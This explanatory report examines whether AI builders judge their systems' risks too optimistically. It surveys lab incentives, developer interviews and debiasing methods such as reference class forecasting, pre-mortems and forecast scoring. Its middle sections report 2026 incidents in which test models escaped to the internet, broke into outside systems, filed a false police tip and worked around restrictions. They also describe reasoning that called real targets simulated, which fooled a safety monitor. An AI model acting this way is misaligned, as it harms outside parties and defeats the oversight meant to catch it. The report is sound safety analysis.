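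The argument could be right, but that depends on how much the careful lab speeds up the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 6% if a careful one does. If the careful lab stays out, the careless company wins and the risk is 10%. If the careful lab competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 8%. But competition gives both companies less time for safety work. If that raises both risks by more than a quarter, the total rises above 10% and the careful lab has made the world more dangerous by competing.

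The lab also has to be right that it is more careful than its rivals, and its judgment is least reliable on this point. Its staff know their own precautions in detail, but their rivals' are mostly secret. If three labs each think they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that he expected something to go wrong with someone's AI system, and added, "Hopefully not ours," a hope the head of any lab could share.

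Coxon saw some of this happening. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, builders are reassured by the belief that *other people's* AI is especially dangerous. Researchers who asked them only how dangerous AI is would miss this kind of reassurance, or even record it as alarm.

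Builders also hope that more capable models will help researchers make later ones safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this argument in September 2026, though he also favored slowing down. The argument holds only if a model becomes useful for safety research before it can mislead the people checking its work. Nobody knows whether that will happen, so people who want to keep building can easily assume it will.

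### Reasons to sound alarmed

Builders can have motives to raise alarm as well as to reassure. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at reported valuations that could approach $2 trillion for Anthropic and exceed $1 trillion for OpenAI. Critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger to raise those valuations and to invite regulation that established companies could afford more easily than new ones.

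Executives tend to want rules that suit their businesses. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes three proposals from July 2026. Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and on techniques for copying models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips, argued for open models that anyone can download and run. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body. Each may believe his own account of the danger, but we would expect this pattern if their interests were affecting their judgment.

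Commercial motives explain employees' alarm less convincingly. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in raising the company's valuation. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but accusing that company of irresponsibility was unlikely to raise its value. People exaggerating for investors should also sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon described the opposite.

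Alarm could still bring attention or a sense of belonging. Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day. At a company where 533 people had signed a letter about slowing down, an employee who thinks the danger is small may feel out of place. But elsewhere in Silicon Valley, alarm can be embarrassing. Sun found that "doomer" had become the industry's lowest-status label, and that people gained more prestige from building something disruptive. Mills's sources were anonymous, so they could expect no public credit for their fears.

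None of these motives shows whether the fears are correct. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to analyze arguments about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over how AI would develop and what would cause what, and seldom over present facts. Predictions about AI's future are hard to check in advance, so hope and fear can influence them more easily.

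### What developers worry about at work

Building AI consists mostly of ordinary product decisions, in which extinction may never come up. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions on their own. Each developer ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their product and explained the order.

Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product. Fourteen mentioned how well the agent did its task, 13 whether people would adopt it and 12 the severity of failures after deployment. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. To explain why they put off safety measures, 22 mentioned the engineering work required, 12 the loss of performance and nine the lack of time. Fifteen described risks as partly outside their control or responsibility, often because another team had built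 the component. One dismissed regulatory concerns as "not really my concern."

These developers could leave the wider harms to someone else, much as Menzies Lyth's nurses passed decisions to their superiors, so they didn't need to believe the harms were unlikely. The study doesn't show that this relieved any anxiety, and deadlines and cost are enough to explain most of the behavior.

Some developers gave a risk higher priority because they didn't understand how to prevent it, which is the opposite of what fear control would predict. But 14 gave a risk lower priority when they trusted the system. One was less concerned about agents inventing tool calls, saying they "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models."

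IBM's developers are not typical of those at frontier AI labs, and all of them had already worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more attentive to risk than average. Still, researchers at frontier labs also have deadlines and divided responsibilities. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may spend a day working out whether a test failed because of a problem with the model or with the test.

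## Where have AI labs misjudged the safety of their own systems?

Events have already shown whether some of the labs' judgments about particular systems were right, though nobody can yet check a builder's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. The clearest misjudgments come from 2026, when models broke into real computer systems that staff thought the models couldn't reach. The labs were testing how well the models could hack, to find out what safeguards the models would need after release. Labs switch off the usual safeguards in such tests to see a model's full ability, so outsiders' safety depends mostly on keeping the model off the internet.

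### OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI assumed that models in its test environment couldn't get onto the internet or contact one another without permission. It had tested the environment, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly blames software flaws that nobody had known about. But staff saw signs of trouble well before the models did any damage outside the company. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

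| 2026 | What the models did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Left one another messages and got onto the internet | One team noticed, but the leaders of the July response didn't know what was going on |
| June 26–27 | Took control of a shared service and probed the internal network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
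| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, made fixes and restarted the tests |
| July 8–13 | Got onto the internet again and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Didn't notice |
| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, asked it, as a customer, whether this affected OpenAI's data |
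| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Followed up an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

OpenAI learned of its models' role in the break-in about nine days after it began, and about eight weeks after the models first got onto the internet. Its question to Hugging Face on July 17 suggests that nobody handling the matter suspected its own models.

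In the technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other models in. These conditions were not so rare by July. Models had been exchanging messages for weeks. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Of the tasks the models discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198.

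OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work but not in these tests. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response," but wrote only that they "could have" in the technical report published the same day.

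### Anthropic's first explanation, and its second

Anthropic wrongly assumed that a test environment built by an outside partner had no internet access, and it told the models so. The connection was open because Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results. Staff began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In one, a model got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

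In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. It dated from January, so the evidence had been there for seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that staff generally checked only a sample of test records. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including one. Checking the internet connection before the tests began would have worked much better.

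In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be mainly operational failures rather than failures of alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend). In their written reasoning, the models had described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped after recognizing that a target was real.

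Anthropic withdrew this explanation on September 9. When researchers restarted the newest model from points within the same run, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. They also edited the records of another model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the systems were real, but the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

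Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle and one without. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake. When researchers later simulated the software incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models.

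Staff had weak evidence both that the extra training made the model lazy and that leaving it out made the model less safe, but they gave more weight to the evidence of laziness. Such uneven treatment can be a sign of motivated reasoning, but the staff's strong preference for the model without the extra training is enough to explain it.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's models also acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during milder tests and ordinary internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behavior, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data.

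On July 18, Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

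Whoever set up this exercise must have either expected the model to do nothing harmful on live pages or not considered the question. Anthropic attributed most of the unintended actions to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence explains the false tip less well, because filling out a form was close to what staff had asked the model to do.

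Anthropic judged that the cases it found had little real-world impact. A month earlier, it had written that the misbehavior in the hacking tests was unlikely to occur in ordinary use. The October cases show that a model can act on real systems in unwanted ways without any instruction to hack, but they were much milder than the misbehavior in the tests, so they don't refute the earlier claim.

### When labs were too cautious

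OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of its language model GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built a similar model.

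OpenAI's delay may still have been a good decision. A precaution against a 10% risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, even if it is worth taking. OpenAI also learned something about misuse from the smaller versions before it released the full model.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude 4 You* that if a lab might need such safeguards soon, it needs them now. This argument about how to act under uncertainty could be right even if Opus 4 turns out to have been harmless. Anthropic made no firm prediction about the model's danger, so its decision doesn't count as an error in either direction.

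Caution has sometimes been useful. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, despite being in a competitive race. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

In most of the known errors, labs judged their systems to be safer than they were. But as with accident records, excessive caution is harder to discover, because if a lab holds back a model that would have done no harm, nobody finds out. The imbalance therefore can't show that labs are optimistic on average.

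### Four mechanisms from past disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that these labs are prone to the same gradual drift as NASA and Boeing, however capable their models become. They identify four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Prior success gives false assurance, because people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, because organizations divide their work. Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate.

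They argue that a lab could complete every safety procedure and still fail, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves, as it did in NASA's launch reviews. They add that each past disaster mainly illustrates one of four mechanisms, while frontier AI labs combine all four and have little experience to draw on.

The argument has more support in the labs' own documents for some mechanisms than for others.

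| Mechanism | What Barkett and colleagues cite for AI | What the labs' documents add |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition between companies and between countries | In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them |
| False assurance from prior success | Benchmark scores and uneventful releases | Anthropic relied on earlier models' records when it assessed Opus 4.6 |
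| Structural secrecy | Departures of safety researchers | OpenAI's July response leaders didn't know what a team had seen in May |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Labs define and enforce their own safety policies | The policies confirm this, but not that oversight was once stronger |

OpenAI's missed warning is the best evidence of structural secrecy, although Barkett and colleagues cite the company's report to document the models' escape, not the warning.

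Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 is an example of false assurance. In February 2026, the company called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible." According to the news site SOFX, much of its confidence came from the model's continuity with earlier ones, which people had used widely without signs of intentional misbehavior. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system the month before, and nobody at Anthropic knew. The incident shows how little one can learn about a new model in a new situation from its predecessor's record, though it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because the model was trying to complete a test, not to sabotage anything. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar argument by Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had worked well in a military tanker, even though the two versions differed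 in important ways.

AI labs do not always give in to production pressure. It may explain why flawed training environments accumulated, but the same company then stopped changing them for a month and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI also paused training, even though the pause was expensive.

The claim that oversight of AI labs has eroded rests mostly on analogy with cases like the 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of that plane's certification work for the US aviation regulator, and managers at the regulator overruled some of their own engineers. AI labs have never had a comparable regulator, so they have judged their own products from the start.

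The central claim, that labs have come to accept warning signs as normal, is also hard to establish. OpenAI's tests resumed on July 7 after a serious near miss, much as the shuttle kept flying with damaged seals. But NASA's engineers had studied the damage repeatedly and grown used to it, while the leaders of OpenAI's response didn't know about the earlier signs. The advice on June 27 not to stop the test fits the claim better, because the staff who gave it had seen the warning, but a single decision can't show a gradual change.

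Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found this kind of drift in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. The review was likely to find drift because it collected studies that applied the idea of normalization.

### How AI differs from shuttles and aircraft

An engineer can measure how deeply hot gas has eroded a seal, but has no comparable way to measure how far a model has departed from its intended behavior. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that it makes AI more worrying because people can't correct departures they can't see. It also makes their theory harder to test, because without a clear standard, observers may disagree about whether a lab has lowered it. The testing incidents are unusually easy to judge because the models clearly should not have reached the internet.

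AI labs can learn from failures much faster than NASA could. The shuttle flew nine times in its busiest year, while Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs in July alone. Anthropic's researchers could also restart a model partway through an incident and change the evidence it was given, whereas NASA could not repeat the Challenger launch in warmer weather to see whether the seals would hold.

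AI models can also produce reassuring explanations of their own conduct. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read that reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July. Builders may therefore need to guard against a model's rationalizations as well as their own.

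Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is too novel for established safety methods. These incidents partly support their position. An unchecked connection, unread records and a warning that stays within one team are familiar kinds of failure, although the monitor that accepted a model's excuse is a much less familiar one.

### Self-reassurance, haste or inexperience?

Inexperience best explains the open connection at Anthropic's partner. Neither company knew about it or had checked carefully enough. Self-reassurance usually involves playing down evidence, and staff had little evidence to play down. When OpenAI's disclosure gave them a reason to look, they found three incidents within two days, which suggests they had not been avoiding bad news.

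Anthropic says haste contributed to its first explanation, but haste alone doesn't explain why the mistake was reassuring. A rushed team should judge itself too harshly about as often as too leniently. The July account also ended with four differences from OpenAI's incident, all favorable to Anthropic. But the models' written reasoning could have misled even a reader with no stake in the matter, and Anthropic publicly corrected its account within six weeks.

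OpenAI's decision on June 27 is the hardest to classify. A hacking test produces suspicious activity by design, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Staff may also have been reluctant to interrupt the run, or told themselves that the models couldn't get any further.

Self-reassurance may have contributed to the June decision and Anthropic's first explanation, but all of these errors can be explained without it. The messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged on June 27 would help explain the June decision. If nobody raised the possibility of harm to outsiders, inexperience is the most likely cause. If someone raised it and the others postponed the discussion to meet a deadline, that would suggest haste. Self-reassurance would be more plausible if they discussed the danger and settled on a comforting answer that they could easily have checked but didn't. Early drafts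 of Anthropic's July account could show whether anyone proposed a harsher explanation and how colleagues responded.

Routine records would be even more useful, because they include decisions that never led to an incident. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms. If haste was the cause, the records should show more mistakes when reviewers had more warnings to check. If inexperience was the cause, the records should show that new reviewers made the most mistakes, including treating harmless environments as dangerous. If reviewers were reassuring themselves, the records should show that they wrongly dismissed frightening warnings more often than equally clear but dull ones, even in weeks with few warnings.

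## Which ways of estimating risk reduce optimism?

A lab can sometimes correct optimistic estimates without knowing why they are optimistic. If its projects usually cost 40% more than their builders predict, it can add 40% to the next estimate, whether the builders are reassuring themselves, lying or making honest mistakes. Researchers have tested several ways of improving estimates, but many of their studies measured something easier than whether accuracy improved, such as how many problems people listed or how confident they felt afterward.

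### The outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years, although he too had just estimated about two years for this team. The team took eight years, and Collins writes in *The outside view* that this misjudgment was not unusual.

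The expert had based his estimate on the details of the plan. An outside view starts from the record of similar cases instead. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*:

1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one (the reference class).
2. Find out how far their results differed from the forecasts.
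3. Adjust the new forecast to match that record.

Flyvbjerg calculated in 2008 that planners of a rail project would have to raise their budget by 40% to have a 50% chance of staying within it, and by 68% to have a 90% chance.

The British government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* recommends adding up to 44% to cost estimates for standard civil engineering and up to 200% to those for developing new equipment. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change. They went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% for earlier projects. But the 38% figure comes from a different study of 50 public projects, so the two groups may not be comparable.

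Park therefore also looked at 68 American projects from the same period that had not used the method. Britain aimed to give each project at least a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of its projects did. The United States aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of its projects stayed within budget. This comparison is better evidence, although the two countries may differ in other ways. A larger budget is also easier to stay within, and contractors may spend the extra money because it is there.

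The correction worked much better for the average than for single projects. Individual British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Decision makers using it would have had a fair idea of how their projects would do as a group, but not of which ones would run far over budget.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method. The results were generally favorable, but a long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement. A study of 57 hydroelectric projects found that the method would have stopped some bad ones and also some that were worth building. Project sponsors can cheat by submitting a lower first estimate when they know that someone will raise it. They can also argue for a smaller correction. According to a post on an LSE blog, the British government started with a high adjustment for its HS2 rail line, then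 reduced it on the grounds that it had plans for managing the risks, though optimistic planners tend to be optimistic about such plans too.

### Which past cases resemble a new model?

Suppose a lab wants to know how likely it is that users will find a reliable way around a new model's filter within six months. It has three possible reference classes. (The figures are invented.)

| Reference class | Releases | Filters that failed | Rate |
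|---|---|---|---|
| This lab's models with the same type of filter | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All of this lab's models | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All frontier labs' models | 80 | 32 | 40% |

An engineer who wants to release the model can argue for the first class because it is the most similar, while a colleague who wants to delay it can argue for the last because it is the largest. The zero in the first row is weak evidence, since a type of filter that fails half the time would still get through four releases without a failure one time in 16. But according to Kunda, people can reason their way to the conclusion they want if they can find some justification for it, and the engineer can use the zero as hers.

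Cantarelli and colleagues describe a partial remedy of gathering a large pool of projects first, then selecting from it by criteria set in advance. A lab could ask someone with no stake in the release to set the criteria, and could show its leaders the rates for all three classes.

Choosing what to compare a project with is harder when nothing similar exists. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so researchers who estimate the cost of one have suggested comparing it with other projects that were equally new and complex. Developers could similarly compare a model that has a new ability with earlier models that introduced new abilities, rather than with a long run of minor updates.

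The record also has to include failures that nobody noticed at the time, such as the break-in that Anthropic didn't know about when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

Counting failures requires a rule for deciding which ones are alike. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups two incidents if the same specific safeguard would have detected or prevented both. Under this rule, someone accidentally leaving a test environment open to the internet is a different kind of incident from a model breaking out of one, because checking the connection beforehand would have prevented only the first.

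Once a lab has grouped its incidents by kind, it can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. If 12 of its last 100 incidents were each the only one of their kind, that chance is roughly 12%. This method, called Good–Turing estimation, assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't estimate how much harm a new kind of incident would do.

The outside view is least useful for catastrophes, because a run of releases without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

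### Imagining that the release has failed

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. Klein popularized the technique in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the project has been a disaster, and everyone privately writes down all the reasons they can think of. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. People can voice doubts without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone to explain the failure.

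In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. Klein cited the experiment as showing that this kind of imagining makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the finding is weaker than that, because the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

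In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a cybersecurity plan. But nobody carried out these plans, so the students' initial confidence may have been justified.

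An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring accuracy. They gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers, working in teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others held a pre-mortem. A panel of experts judged that the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. These teams were also better at spotting the unlikely problems that had been missed in the real project the plan came from. But there were only about 20 teams, and finding more risks doesn't show that a team can estimate their probability correctly.

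Pre-mortems can also give people excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted things such as basketball results or their own progress toward a health goal. Pre-mortems made people less confident but more inclined to blame the imagined failure on luck or other things outside their control. People who did pre-mortems also did no more to improve their results than people who did other exercises. A lab's staff might similarly imagine an unusually brilliant attacker and conclude that they could have done nothing.

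Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI labs hold a pre-mortem before each deployment and work out the chain of decisions that could lead to failure. Asking about decisions may help with the problem Gandhi found, because it directs attention to the lab's own potential mistakes.

There is little public evidence that frontier labs hold pre-mortems, but they might have reason to keep them private. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used the technique in the US government with a trusted group and kept no written record, partly because a leak could have undermined support for the strategy under discussion. A lab that expects lawsuits might do the same, but then nobody could check later whether it had foreseen a failure and ignored it. Written records are possible even in dangerous work. EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years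 at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique very effective at identifying risks, though the contractors were assessing their own practice.

### Considering the opposite

Simply trying to be fair doesn't seem to reduce people's bias much. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies to read, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. Students told to be as objective as possible still found the study they agreed with more convincing. The researchers told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and these students showed no such bias.

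A reviewer who finds a fault in a safety test that a model failed can ask whether she would have noticed the fault if the model had passed. Listing the test's weaknesses before she sees the result would be safer still, because she wouldn't have to imagine a different result.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff (1997) tried a similar remedy on the traffic-accident lawsuit, in which people's randomly assigned roles had distorted their predictions of the judge's ruling. The two sides' predictions normally differed by about $21,800, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When people first listed the weaknesses of their own case, the gap shrank to about $4,700 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. The roles had caused most of the gap, so a smaller gap meant less bias, although agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

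In related experiments, warning people about the bias had no effect on the gap, and having them write an essay for the other side seemed, if anything, to widen it. Asking for a long list can also backfire. In a 2002 study of hindsight, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard and were more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. A release team might therefore ask each member for the two most serious weaknesses in the case for release, rather than every weakness they can find.

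### Assigned critics and real ones

An organization can also assign a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized a plan than when an expert simply recommended it.

A critic who sincerely disagrees may be more useful than one assigned to disagree. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate privately believed the position she was defending. People may dismiss an objection more easily when they know someone was assigned to make it. However, the experiment did not measure estimates of risk.

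A lab deciding on a release could assign the role of critic to an employee who already opposes it. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to accept and reward "curmudgeons," meaning extremely critical thinkers. A lab that has hired mostly optimists may not have many such people.

Anthropic has used an arrangement somewhere between the two. In 2025 it published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, along with a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in such arguments. Critics with a permanent role can build expertise and may sincerely disagree, but they still share an employer with the people they criticize.

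### Scoring forecasts

A lab can find out whether its staff are optimistic by recording their predictions and checking what happens. People are well calibrated if things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as a simple measure of unbiased judgment, but notes that well-calibrated people can still make bad decisions.

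The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are two imaginary reviewers' forecasts for the month after a release:

| Event | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Happened? | A's score | B's score |
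|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users find a reliable way around the filter | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The filter misses over 5% of new test attacks | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| The lab has to withdraw a feature | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| An intruder gets into a staff account | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.138** | **0.095** |

Reviewer A, the optimist, did better on three of the four questions but worse overall, because she was badly wrong about the event that happened. Four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, but a lab could collect hundreds in a year.

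Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gave a test of this kind to 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries. Most of the questions concerned present facts. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Their average score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

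Before the test, a randomly chosen group of the officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution, and even the warned officials scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

Such caution can go too far. Friedman advises people to give outcomes they consider unlikely a probability closer to 40% than to 10%. That advice suits the questions in his survey, but an engineer who applied it to every conceivable disaster would never approve anything. Moving answers toward 50% compensates for officials' overconfidence but doesn't make them better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

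Training may make forecasts more accurate, not just more cautious. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to training in skills such as using past frequencies. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year and improved Brier scores by around 10% in each of four years. But telling people their scores may not be enough. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, Martin and Mandel (2025) gave people feedback after every answer and found no improvement in calibration.

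The best evidence on how people forecast their own projects also shows optimism. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected 18,060 sales forecasts from 6,594 American businesses, most of them small. Owners could win money by predicting their next three months' sales to within 10%. They overestimated sales by 16% on average. In one round they put their chance of winning at about 63%, but across all rounds they won 18% of the time.

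Bloom and colleagues tried four remedies in randomized trials. Practice on imaginary businesses had no measurable effect, and neither did thinking through best and worst cases, which is similar to a pre-mortem. Larger rewards barely improved accuracy, but they did reduce average optimism, unlike in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. Asking owners to look up their recent sales before forecasting cut their average optimism by about a third. The benefit had disappeared by the next survey, even though the owners could have looked up the same figures again. A lab would probably do better to show its reviewers the relevant record every time than to train them once and expect them to look for it.

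### Why rare catastrophes are hard to score

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and an optimistic builder estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000. After 100 releases there has probably been no catastrophe, in which case the builder has a slightly better Brier score than a colleague who gave the correct figure. The colleague's score would be reliably better only after roughly 20,000 releases.

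Labs can instead score forecasts of more frequent events that might lead to a catastrophe, like those in the table of two reviewers. If users regularly get past filters sooner than a reviewer predicts, her colleagues have reason to doubt her when she says that the chance of a catastrophe is tiny. A good record is weaker evidence in her favor. She may be right that a filter has a 30% chance of failing but wrong by a factor of ten about how often such a failure would lead to an attack, and her scores wouldn't reveal that error.

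In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy called for staff to make informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing. If Anthropic scored these forecasts and published the results, outsiders could see whether its staff tend to underestimate how much their models will improve.

### Having to explain an estimate

People may also estimate more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that this works only under certain conditions. People think more openly and critically when they know before making a judgment that they will have to justify how they reached it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to adopt them. If they learn about the audience only after committing to a judgment, they look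 for ways to defend it. Holding people accountable for the outcome instead of the process can make them cling to a failing plan.

Lab staff usually know that their executives want to release the model, so having to explain a risk estimate to those executives could make the estimate more optimistic. A lab could instead tell reviewers, before they see any results, that they will have to explain their reasoning to experts from outside the project. This would not prevent mistakes caused by missing knowledge. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can make people pay more attention to irrelevant details because they want to appear thorough.

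### Would calmer people judge risk better?

If fear leads people to deny a danger, making the truth less threatening should make it easier to accept. In *self-affirmation*, people reflect on something they value that has nothing to do with the threat, often by writing about it for a few minutes. A smoker who has just written about being a good father may find it easier to admit that smoking could kill him, because his self-respect now depends less on having been sensible about cigarettes.

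In 2015, Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled experiments on how self-affirmation exercises affect people's responses to health warnings. The exercises made people slightly more willing to accept the warnings, by 0.17 standard deviations, so the average person who had done one was more accepting than about 57% of those who hadn't. The effect on behavior was somewhat larger, at 0.32 standard deviations.

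If self-affirmation made engineers accept every warning, it would replace one error with another. In an experiment by Joshua Correll, Steven Spencer and Mark Zanna (2004), self-affirmation instead made students who cared about a political issue better at telling strong arguments about it from weak ones. The experiment did not test judgments of technical risk. A lab could easily try the exercise before a release review, but it has no good evidence that this would improve its risk estimates.

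The research so far doesn't show that calmer people judge risk better. In the experiments on fear, people tended to misjudge the pattern that threatened them, but those who dreaded giving a speech were better at taking in bad news about other risks. Calming someone could therefore make her less inclined to deny a danger, but it could also make her less inclined to look for one.

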